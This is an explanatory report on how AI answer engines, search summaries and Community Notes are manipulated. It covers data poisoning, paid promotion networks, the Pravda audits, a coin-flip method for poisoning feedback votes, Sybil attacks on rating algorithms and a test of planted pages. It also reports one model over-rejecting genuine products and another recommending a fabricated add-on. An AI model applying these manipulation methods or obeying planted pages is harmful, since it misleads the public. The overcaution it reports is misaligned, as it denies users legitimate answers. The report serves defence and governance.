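# Governing AI information services under persistent attack

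## What are AI information services, and why does the attack on them never end?

An AI information service is a widely used service in which an AI system finds, selects, summarises or labels information for the public. Examples include chatbots with web search, the AI summaries that search engines place above their links, and crowd-rated context systems such as Community Notes on the social network X. In Community Notes, volunteers write and rate short notes on misleading posts, and an algorithm decides which notes the public sees. Many AI information services are answer engines, which retrieve web pages and use a language model to write one answer from them.

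AI information services have very large audiences. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that more than a billion people use its search summaries. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 700 million generative AI users in China by mid-2026, 76% of whom said they used it to get answers to questions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) observes that such systems often replace ordinary search altogether, so their reliability directly affects the choices people make.

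An answer engine compares sources for readers, who would have to do this themselves with a list of links. Anyone who can change its answer can therefore reach people who may never look at the alternatives. Some parties stand to gain money from this and others political influence, so they keep trying, watch the defence and adapt to it. This report calls such manipulation persistent attack.

### From a question to an answer

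A language model is a large set of numerical weights. The developer starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts the next word well. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of "four score and seven", where the most likely next word is "years". This stage, called pre-training, stores a good part of the world's written knowledge in the weights. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations or replies that reviewers have graded, so that it can hold a conversation. Some developers later train the model again on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

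A model's training data stop at some date, so it has no information about what happened afterwards. The service fills this gap with retrieval, fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. In May, Google (2026) released a guide for website owners that gives the example of a person asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds.

The model first writes several related queries, which Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, these might cover the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing them. Google's search system looks for matching pages in its index of the web, so a page outside the index cannot appear. The ranking systems that order the ordinary links also choose the pages for the AI answer. The service then gives the model one long stream of text containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which come before any user's question), the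 question about the lawn and the material from the chosen pages. The model uses this text to write a few paragraphs, perhaps on mowing, weedkiller and reseeding, and the service adds links to pages that support them.

The service ranks pages, but nobody in this sequence tests a herbicide, so the answer is right or wrong depending on the ranking. Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions to nine assistants. When at least one cited page named a promoted brand, the answer also named it in 59% of cases, compared with 15% when no cited page did. This is a correlation, and some of those brands had honest coverage too, but it is consistent with answers depending on which pages rank well.

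### Four places where an attacker can enter

The training data is the first place an attacker can interfere with a model. Data poisoning means planting material that a model will learn from or retrieve, in order to change what it says. Training sets are far too large for anyone to check by hand, and Rescorla points out that developers have no independent record of the truth to filter them against. In an experiment he cites, 250 planted examples were enough for a successful attack, so the size of a training set does not protect a model. Russia's "Pravda" network publishes large amounts of material for AI developers to collect. An attacker who wants to change a model's weights must wait until a developer trains on the planted text.

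Retrieved pages can affect answers much faster, because the model reads them when a user asks a question. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that answer engines cite or repeat it. It can be legitimate, as when a shop describes its products clearly. Tang and colleagues studied deceptive GEO in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor, noted which accounts published them, and used the client names in those accounts' other articles to find more accounts. Their analysis covers 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that they classify as paid promotion. On the video platform Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, but the operation hardly needs human readers as long as a search system picks up its articles.

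A third way to attack is through user ratings, which take two forms. One is the vote on a chatbot's reply. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how a user with no special access could abuse it. Because the attacker cannot write the model's reply, they ask the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for one result and a false one for the other. They then vote up the false statement whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model can repeat the falsehood to other people. In the experiments, this worked for an invented animal called a "wag" and for fake financial news.

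It is unclear how far that result generalizes. The models were small, at seven billion weights, and in the main runs a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports earlier work in which training on human feedback held up until at least 5% of the data were bad, which may be impractical for an attacker. The two findings are compatible, since a tenth is above that threshold, but one person could hardly supply a tenth of the votes on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Hillel and colleagues reply that other research on poisoned training data found the absolute number of bad examples to matter more than their share. If that also holds for votes, a large user base protects a service much less than it appears to.

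The other form of rating is a vote on a piece of context. Community Notes uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards content approved by people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated accounts that build up rating histories typical of opposing camps, then all approve the same note. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes for its operator, which gave the team close knowledge of the system but is also a conflict of interest, as the paper discloses.

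Their scenario is a fake-identity attack, or Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent people or sources. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by John Douceur, who showed that a distributed system without a central authority cannot in general stop one party from presenting several identities. The GEO network does something similar with publishers instead of voters, using many accounts with news-style names to post for the same client in the same weeks.

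The last entry point is the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model. Outsiders can sometimes read it, but changing it normally requires inside access. The operator can also retrain the model or intercept particular questions before they reach it. A planted page has to compete with other pages to influence an answer, but a changed instruction can affect every user at once.

### Who attacks, and what they gain

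Commercial promoters want sales. Most clients in the Chinese network sell ordinary products and services. Tang and colleagues put consumer goods at 36% of the placements for lesser-known brands, health products at 17% and financial services at 14%. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. The new trade looks respectable by comparison, but a misleading recommendation for liver tablets or a stock-tipping service can still do serious harm.

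States want to change what people believe, often in other countries. Partisans want to win elections or arguments, and on a crowd-rated system they may only try to keep an awkward correction hidden. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) adds commercial content farms, fraudsters and a substantial industry that profits from undermining trust in scientific medicine. It also warns that these motives mix, so a financial scam may come with a medical falsehood.

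Insiders and owners already have access to the system. An employee who can edit the system prompt might change it for money or out of conviction, without the owner's knowledge. An owner can order a change to get flattering answers or silence on an unwelcome subject. Rescorla cites the period when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Musk effusively after its developers had tuned it. He also notes that it is hard to draw the line between censorship and the removal of undesirable content, because a critic and the operator may describe the same change differently.

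Exposing these attacks does not end them. On 15 March 2026 China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that had made major assistants recommend a product that did not exist. In the network Tang and colleagues studied, the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall afterwards, but the format of the placements changed. Ranked lists, which the programme had shown as evidence, fell from 50% of the titles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. A bicycle brand's campaign kept using rankings until the end of August, then switched within days. In early September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms, chiefly "corrections" that dismissed rankings or AI answers as misleading before giving the brand's "real" standing. The switch coincided with a regulator's bulletin against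 such marketing. Tang and colleagues note that titles alone cannot show whether the network was evading scrutiny or its clients had begun to buy something else. In either case, a filter trained on the spring's articles would have missed many of the autumn's.

### False content, hidden instructions and honest error

A hostile page can attack a model with a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content for the model to obey, or with a lie. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, explains the difference with a website that sells airline tickets for £100. In one version, the page instructs the AI system to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the other, it advertises a 90% refund after three days. The refund offer is useful information if it is true and an attack if it is false, but a scan for hidden commands will not detect the attack because the page contains no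 instructions.

Each problem is hard to solve completely for a different reason. Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and documents in a single stream. Markers separate the parts, but Rescorla reports that the model doesn't reliably keep them apart, that nobody knows a robust defence, and that there may not be one with current designs. False content works because true and false sentences look alike, so the service has to check other evidence and the source's record to catch a lie.

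Schlichtkrull tested this with 60 invented scenarios, in which 19 models from 2024 and 2025 had to decide whether a misleading document belonged in a summary for the user. Without help, they accepted between 62% and 98% of the documents. Adding a fact-check and a warning about the source cut this to 10% or less for every model but one. So the models could use good evidence when given it. A working service would have to find that evidence itself for each doubtful claim, which would take time and money.

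Some wrong answers are honest errors, with no attacker behind them. Google lists several kinds for its own services. The model may state something false with confidence (a "hallucination"), misread a page, miss its context, or run into a data void, a subject on which the web holds hardly any good material. In 2024 Google's summaries advised people to eat rocks and to use glue to stop cheese from sliding off pizza, though nobody had attacked them. Readers usually cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from malice or accident, but the difference matters to the people running the service because an attacker can study the repair and come back with a different attack. Data voids arise innocently, but Ferentinos and colleagues describe how hostile groups fill them on purpose, since a handful of pages can pass for the best authority on an obscure subject.

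An answer can be slanted without containing a false statement. China's advertising law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, and by that standard an unlabelled promotional article is covert advertising even if every sentence in it is accurate. Google's spam policy prohibits making separate pages for every variation of a search when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

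### What governance covers

Governing an AI information service involves four jobs: making rules about sources, answers and acceptable conduct; enforcing those rules; testing whether they work; and holding the power to reverse decisions that turn out to be wrong.

One company can do all four. Google writes the content policies for its search summaries, runs the automated systems that block spam and forbidden material, and tests the product with quality raters and with red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its faults. Users can send feedback, but Google decides what to do with it. X's Community Notes divides the work more widely. X writes the scoring rule, volunteers make the judgements, and outsiders can run their own tests because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. X still handles repairs to the algorithm. A note's status locks after two weeks, which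 limits how late new ratings can undo a bad result.

Public authorities intervene from outside the services. After the March broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI applications, and in one bulletin it described malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues object that such actions reach only individual vendors and articles, even though a single client's placements can come from nearly two hundred accounts.

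### A simple model of attack cost

If no defence is complete, a governor of such a service can still ask whether an attack is worth the attacker's while. Attack cost is all that an attacker must spend or risk to make a service give a chosen false or slanted answer. The following model sets it against the gain. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has fitted it to a real service. An attack pays when

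s·v·a·(D + R) > F + n·c + q·L

| Term | Meaning | Example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | chance of success | 0.5 | distribution may lower it |
| v | value to the attacker of each reader reached | $0.05 | none of the three defences |
| a | readers per hour | 1,000 | distribution lowers it if readers use several services |
| D + R | hours to detect the attack, plus hours to repair the damage | 240 | recoverability shortens both; transparency shortens D |
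| F | fixed cost of preparing the attack | $500 | transparency may lower it, which helps the attacker |
| n | identities or sources needed | 50 | distribution raises it |
| c | price of each identity or source | $10 | identity checks raise it |
| q | chance of a penalty | 0.1 | transparency raises it |
| L | size of the penalty | $1,000 | law and contracts set it |

With these values, the attack earns $25 for every hour it stays up (0.5 × $0.05 × 1,000), or $6,000 over ten days. It costs $500 for preparation, $500 for fifty identities and $100 for the expected penalty, or $1,100 in all, so the attacker makes a profit of $4,900.

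If the service finds and repairs the manipulation within 24 hours, the attacker's gain drops to $600 and the attack loses money. The attacker breaks even at 44 hours. If repair still takes ten days but the service spreads its trust so widely that the attacker needs 600 identities, the gain stays at $6,000 but the cost rises to $6,600. Penalties do less in this example. A $1,000 fine would raise the cost only to $2,000 even if it were certain to be imposed. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to reach $50,000 before the attack stopped being profitable.

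Parts of the formula resemble published work. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of attacking a single community note as a fixed cost plus the cost of accounts and votes. Ten ratings from accounts that cost about $3 a month each come to $30.50, nearly all of it for the accounts. This estimate covers only the core of the scoring rule, and X has further safeguards. They calculate that the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts if the service took its verdict from a random 1% of raters. The penalty term resembles a condition in *FedMark-FM* (2026), a design for markets in data for adapting AI models. Under that condition, poisoning is unprofitable once the chance of detection times the penalty, plus a discount for risky contributions, reaches the gain.

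The term n·c assumes that the attacker pays the full price for every identity. Maleki and colleagues show that the cost falls when identities share a resource, such as a phone number. Let K be the price of a phone number, m the number of accounts that one number can verify, and e the other costs of each account. With separate numbers, n accounts cost n(K + e). With shared numbers, they cost K⌈n/m⌉ + n·e, where n/m is rounded up. If the $10 in the example consists of $9 for the number and $1 for the rest, and one number serves five accounts, then fifty accounts cost $140 instead of $500. Using published prices for phone verification, they found that n·c overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They prefer to cap sharing tightly enough to remove the discount, which does not raise the cost for an honest person with one account.

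Transparency is the awkward entry in the table because it helps both defenders and attackers. Open data let outsiders spot manipulation sooner and make a penalty more likely, but they also show attackers how the system works. Selvam and colleagues estimated that building a model to predict how X's algorithm would score a note would cost almost nothing, because X publishes its code and ratings.

The model treats each attack as a single attempt, but a persistent attacker pays the $500 for preparation once and reuses it. Later attempts then cost $600, exactly what they earn before a 24-hour repair, so in this example one-day repair only just keeps repeat attacks from being profitable. The model also takes s as given, as if the right number of sources produced a known chance of success. Tang and colleagues found no relation between how much a client published and how often assistants named it,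 and they could not explain why some product categories were receptive and others were not. The model also values every hour equally, but a false claim about a candidate may earn its whole value on the day before the vote, so a repair the next morning comes too late. Finally, the model omits harm to readers. At 1,000 readers an hour, bad medical advice that is repaired after one day has still reached 24,000 people.

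Some attackers don't fit this calculation. An owner who changes the system prompt needs no fake identities and almost no preparation, so they have little to lose except the penalty. A state may not be seeking profit, so no dollar cost would make it give up. But its budget is finite, so the same money buys less influence when each answer costs more or lasts for less time.

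## How well do real manipulation campaigns work, and what do they cost?

The formula for attack cost includes the attack's probability of success, and the worked example used an assumed value of 0.5. Evidence from real and simulated attacks puts the probability between zero and about 0.75, depending largely on which question the attacker wants to influence.

AI answers to some questions are very easy to manipulate. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his own website. He made up a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. He recalls in a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*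 reports that the work took about 20 minutes and that hardly anyone searches for the subject.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title from him with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI service kept naming Germain. He suspects that by then his claim had more pages behind it, including some blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was untrue. His guess fits the simplest reading of the two attempts, which is that one page was enough when no others covered the subject, but not once a few others existed.

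Germain also found companies doing this in earnest. In one case, answers about a medical product drew on a fake study a company had put online. The hot dog joke can't show how often such attempts work on subjects people really ask about, where the attacker has competition.

### A paid network and nine assistants

The Chinese GEO network that Tang and colleagues studied works on subjects of that kind. The researchers traced its accounts starting from the two articles they had ordered. They used a language model to list likely clients from the titles of each account's other articles. They then dropped famous brands and generic products, searched three content platforms for the remaining names, and examined every account they found.

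The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: writing about several clients, sharing a title with another account promoting the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then searched the accepted accounts for more client names and stopped when new searches found few new accounts, which left them with 3,755 network accounts. They collected the articles from 2,016 of these, set aside 31 genuine news outlets and analysed the remaining 1,985.

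Only the two ordered articles are certain to be paid placements. The other 466,357 are inferred, and checks on them gave mixed results. In a hand-labelled sample of 72 accounts, 60 of the 65 that the rule had accepted belonged to the network. But the sample held only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule had wrongly accepted five of them, so nobody knows how many innocent accounts are in the total. The researchers also estimate that the search missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could in principle have found.

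The typical product is a ranked list that answers a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, with the client at the top. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, such lists grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Much of the text comes from templates. One "top ten" of anti-wrinkle creams appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Some pairs of accounts copied each other's titles across platforms, typically after about half an hour. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of these placements used a supposed traditional ranking of "one king and four queens", with the client as king.

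To see what came of all this, Tang and colleagues put questions to nine assistants in October 2026, five of them Chinese services and the rest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's two AI search products. A first set of ten questions, most of them asked three times, produced 254 answers. For the nine questions about product categories, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could still open. The network's share of these pages depends on the rule for attributing them:

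| Rule | Which pages count | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | a network account wrote the page | 4.5% |
| Extended | also pages whose title or byline matches the network's, which catches copies on other sites | 7.2% |
| Broad | also any page that names the client | 20% |

The strict rule misses copies that the researchers did not recognise, and the broad rule includes honest coverage of the client, so the true share is probably between the two. Baidu's assistant Wenxin relied on the network most, at 18% by the strict rule and 38% by the broad one. DeepSeek relied on it least, at 5% even by the broad rule.

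The platform an account published on strongly affected whether AI assistants cited it. Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform. Of the accounts that had promoted the tested clients, 13 of the 62 on Baijiahao were cited by at least one assistant, compared with only 4 of the 391 on Bilibili. An attacker who knows which platform an engine favours can therefore achieve more with a few accounts there than with hundreds elsewhere.

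### Why 52% is not a success rate

A second set of questions covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The client's name appeared in 52% of 334 answers from eight assistants, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. We can't tell how much of that 52% the campaigns caused, even though it looks high for little-known brands, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them anyway. The campaigns added two percentage points if the brands would otherwise have appeared in half the answers, but 47 if they would have appeared in one in twenty. A company that can pay for months of promotion may well also have shops, customers and honest reviews, which could lead assistants to name it without a campaign.

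Comparing the clients with the category leaders shows only how close the clients came to the top of the market. Testing the campaigns' effect would require a comparison with similar brands that bought no placements, or with the same brands before they bought any. The clients scored 16 points behind the leaders, but that difference is uncertain because it is based on 14 questions. Tang and colleagues estimate that the clients could plausibly be anywhere from 37 points behind the leaders to 7 points ahead.

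Two tests support the finding that clients who buy more placements do not appear more often. Across the 14 clients, the correlation between placements in the past year and appearances in answers was slightly negative, but well within what chance would produce. The researchers then tested 40 more clients, sorted into four groups by number of placements. The assistants named 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30, which shows no trend.

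Placements could still work despite this result. An assistant reads only a handful of pages per answer, so once one placement is among them, further copies may add little. Clients missing from assistants' answers may also buy more placements to try to get in, which would hide a real effect. And all 14 clients in the main comparison had published at least twenty ranked lists, so the comparison can't show the difference between having some placements and having none.

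The product category mattered much more than the volume. The assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. Tang and colleagues checked whether a dominant market leader was keeping clients out of some categories, but the data did not support that explanation.

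The answers about bicycles show how much the results for a single claim can vary between AI services. Wenxin repeated the "one king and four queens" ranking in two of three attempts, and more than half of the references for its answers had the brand or the ranking in their titles. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

These results need some caution because they describe models well behind the ones people now use. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o and its smaller version, both 2024 models, and the Gemini answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also asked every question from the United States and could not access Doubao, ByteDance's assistant.

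### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network serves a state rather than a client, and the dispute about its success involves many of the same measurement problems. Its roughly 150 websites, in dozens of languages, republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads the sites. One of the main English-language ones had about 955 visitors a month.

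NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots for *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts chose 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network and put each to every chatbot in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to a Pravda article that spread a false claim.

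Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure from their own audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

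The wording of the questions probably accounts for part of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which may lead a chatbot to explain a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network and demanded a yes or no, which prompts the chatbot to check the claim. A third of NewsGuard's prompts also came from the malign set. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that such prompts draw out more falsehoods, but that innocent and leading ones produced them too.

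Alyukov and colleagues also objected that NewsGuard had not published its full prompts and had mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The second objection seems to conflict with NewsGuard's published definitions, which put refutations in a separate category. However, those definitions count an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim.

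The two audits differ less on links than on falsehoods. Chatbots linked to the network in 12% of answers in NewsGuard's audit and 8% in the later one. Products varied widely within that 8%. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site, Grok did so in 6 of 104 answers, and Copilot did so in 28, more than a quarter of its answers. Yet Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, without citing the network once. Counting links is therefore a poor way to count false answers, and people can learn little about the chatbot they use from an average over several.

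### Seeding or a lack of good sources?

NewsGuard called the network's method "LLM grooming", a form of data poisoning that relies on volume. Alyukov and colleagues instead blamed data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have not covered. When asked about one, the model writes its answer from whatever the search returns, which can happen without anyone targeting the model.

Alyukov and colleagues' evidence comes from sorting the questions by how much reliable coverage existed. Three were general, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. Five came from NewsGuard's list and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. Five more asked about details that only Pravda sites had reported, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and these produced 20 citations in 160 answers. The researchers add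 that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. They argue that it would concentrate on obscure topics if it were aiming at data voids.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without having to find them first. A made-up event also starts as a data void, because honest reporters have nothing to report until someone asks them to debunk it. The void explains why a search system picked the page, but somebody still had to publish it, so both explanations can be right.

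Their data do count against the stronger claim that sheer volume has changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects. If it had, some of the 96 answers to general questions should have shown it. But the sample is small and covers only English questions about a few prominent stories on one day in April 2025.

Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's weights. NewsGuard's report, published in early March 2025, quotes a chatbot that cited a Pravda article from 20 February. The chatbot almost certainly found that article through search, because two weeks is too short for a developer to train and release a model. A service can correct an error that comes from search by no longer retrieving the page, which is much faster than retraining a model.

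### What the audits of 2026 add

Researchers have since run larger tests, and their results differ even more. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a November 2026 study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, examined answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions.

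| Audit | Answers | Subject of the questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from 10 chatbots | 15 false claims from Pravda sites | repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 from 4 chatbots | 13 yes-or-no questions | confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, via InternetUA, July 2026 | 3,000 from 5 models | claims from the sanctioned foundation | supporting or amplifying the claim | about 1 in 6 |
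| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from 2 models | contested topics in data voids | repeating contested or false claims | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 from 4 assistants | the Latvian election | citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 4% in Latvian, 10% in English, 35% in Russian |

Each row counts something different, so these percentages do not form a trend. A chatbot can cite a hostile source to refute it, and a "contested" claim need not be false. GDI chose its questions because good coverage was missing, so its 70% is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. The figure does support the data-void explanation, and it comes from recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. In the Demos test, 52% of answers rebutted the claim outright, but another 31% used it without saying where it came from.

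The Latvian result may be the most useful for someone running a service. When the same four assistants answered questions about the same election, hostile-state sources appeared almost nine times as often in Russian answers as in Latvian ones. These sources did not become more common as the vote approached, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. An English-only audit, like that of Alyukov and colleagues, would have missed most of this.

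The most reassuring evidence comes from *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), which describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Greene and Shapiro built a system to audit chatbots on a large scale and found that leading ones repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. This held for questions about the Kremlin's own narratives, and even more for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to small samples. But sample size alone cannot explain a gap as wide as 5% to 70%, and the choice of topic looks at least as important.

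Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from the openly state-run Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, which the EU has sanctioned, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This test measures whether services respect sanctions, not whether anyone has fooled them.

### A controlled test of planted pages

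Audits of live services can't separate the effect of a planted page from that of everything else on the web. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) isolated that effect by controlling the search results the model received. The researchers wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a brand for the attacker to promote in each. A program between the model and the search engine returned real Google results but replaced one or three of them with fabricated pages. An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the attacker's brand.

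They ran each question once without an attack and six times with different planted material, on 13 models:

| Planted material | Average success over 13 models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text posing as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
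| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The models were good at ignoring hidden commands and much worse at judging false evidence. In a further experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model overall, the researchers varied the number of planted pages. When the pages appeared to come from independent sources, the attack's success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same page made almost no difference. This may partly explain why the Chinese network's volume did not predict its results, since so much of its content came from shared templates. The finding is also relevant to whether a service should count coordinated pages as one source.

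The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 0% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Smaller, cheaper models usually did worse than larger ones from the same company. For example, 12.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0% against Sonnet, and 20.1% succeeded against DeepSeek's cheaper model, compared with 9.1% against its larger one. Chen and colleagues warn that how safe a service is can come to depend on its price if users of a cheap service have no way to notice the difference.

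An attack can also affect an answer without winning a recommendation. Among failed attacks that used three pages citing one another, 15% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim. A model can resist attacks by being so strict that it rejects genuine products too. When Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine product or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases without any attack. A model that is nearly immune on one kind of question can also fail completely on another. GPT-5.4 mini had fallen for under 1% of the main attacks, but in all ten attacked OpenClaw cases it recommended a fabricated add-on and gave the command to install it.

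Two features of the test limit what it can predict. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the first drafts of the fabricated pages, judged the answers and was one of the 13 models tested, although a second judge from another company agreed with it on a sample. More importantly, the program guaranteed that the model would see the planted pages, whereas a real attacker first has to get them into the search results.

### Prices, and what they buy

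Published prices for these attacks are scarce. The lowest price for placements comes from a Securities Times report of 18 March 2026, which Tang and colleagues cite under its headline, "Poisoning an AI model for 9.9 yuan" (less than two dollars). The report described vendors who distribute articles to a dozen content platforms and promise that the assistant will give the client as its answer. Tang and colleagues do not give the price of the two articles they ordered, so there is no second figure for comparison.

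If each placement cost 9.9 yuan, the bicycle brand's 1,185 placements would have cost about 11,700 yuan over 28 months. This estimate is probably too low, since it applies the lowest price in a headline to the whole campaign. But even ten times that amount would be small for a national advertiser.

The only figure we have for the cost of fake accounts is the $3 a month per X account that Selvam and colleagues used in 2026. That figure is for accounts that rate notes, and an account that can publish on Baijiahao may cost more or less. NewsGuard calls the Pravda network well funded but gives no budget for it. By contrast, Germain used a website he already had and spent nothing extra.

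All these are prices for trying. To find the price of a changed answer, one has to divide by the chance that an attempt works, and for an attack through retrieval that chance has three parts:

chance of success = P(the service searches) × P(it retrieves the page, if it searches) × P(the answer endorses the claim, if it retrieves the page)

In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) uses a similar breakdown to review 45 studies of GEO. He finds strong evidence on the last part, that changing a page the engine has already retrieved can change the answer. In one experiment on commercial systems, manipulated pages raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%. He finds much less evidence on the middle part. None of the studies shows a technique that reliably gets a page retrieved over time and across services. In another experiment, rewriting pages'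 text to suit the model made search systems less likely to find them, and final citations fell by 6%.

An attack's success depends heavily on whether the model retrieves the planted page. In one study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT searched the web in about 42% of attempts. Suppose that a search on a crowded subject has a one-in-ten chance of retrieving the page, and that the model then endorses it 31% of the time, as Gemini 3 Flash did on average. The attack succeeds in 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.31, or about 1.3%, of answers. On a subject with few other pages, the chance of retrieval might be nine in ten, which raises the success rate to about 12%. At 10 yuan an attempt, the expected cost of one success falls from about 770 yuan to 85. The retrieval chances are invented, and the search and endorsement rates come from different systems, but the calculation shows why sparsely covered subjects are so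 valuable to an attacker. It probably understates the difference, because the model also finds less evidence against the planted claim on those subjects.

Success may not last, either. In another study in the review, only 18% of the pages behind Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary search results. An attacker who wants to stay in the answer has to keep publishing, which would explain why the longest campaigns run by the Chinese network's larger clients typically last 196 days.

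### When a cheap attack succeeds

Cheap content works most clearly in data voids, which are topics that few or no other sources cover. Germain needed only one page because no other page discussed the contest, and Pravda sites turned up when the question concerned something that only they had reported. Cheap content does worse where a solid public record exists. Tang and colleagues asked the assistants whether one stock-advice company was reliable. Some answers cited articles the network had published to defend the company, but 19 of 25 answers still mentioned that a regulator had penalized it.

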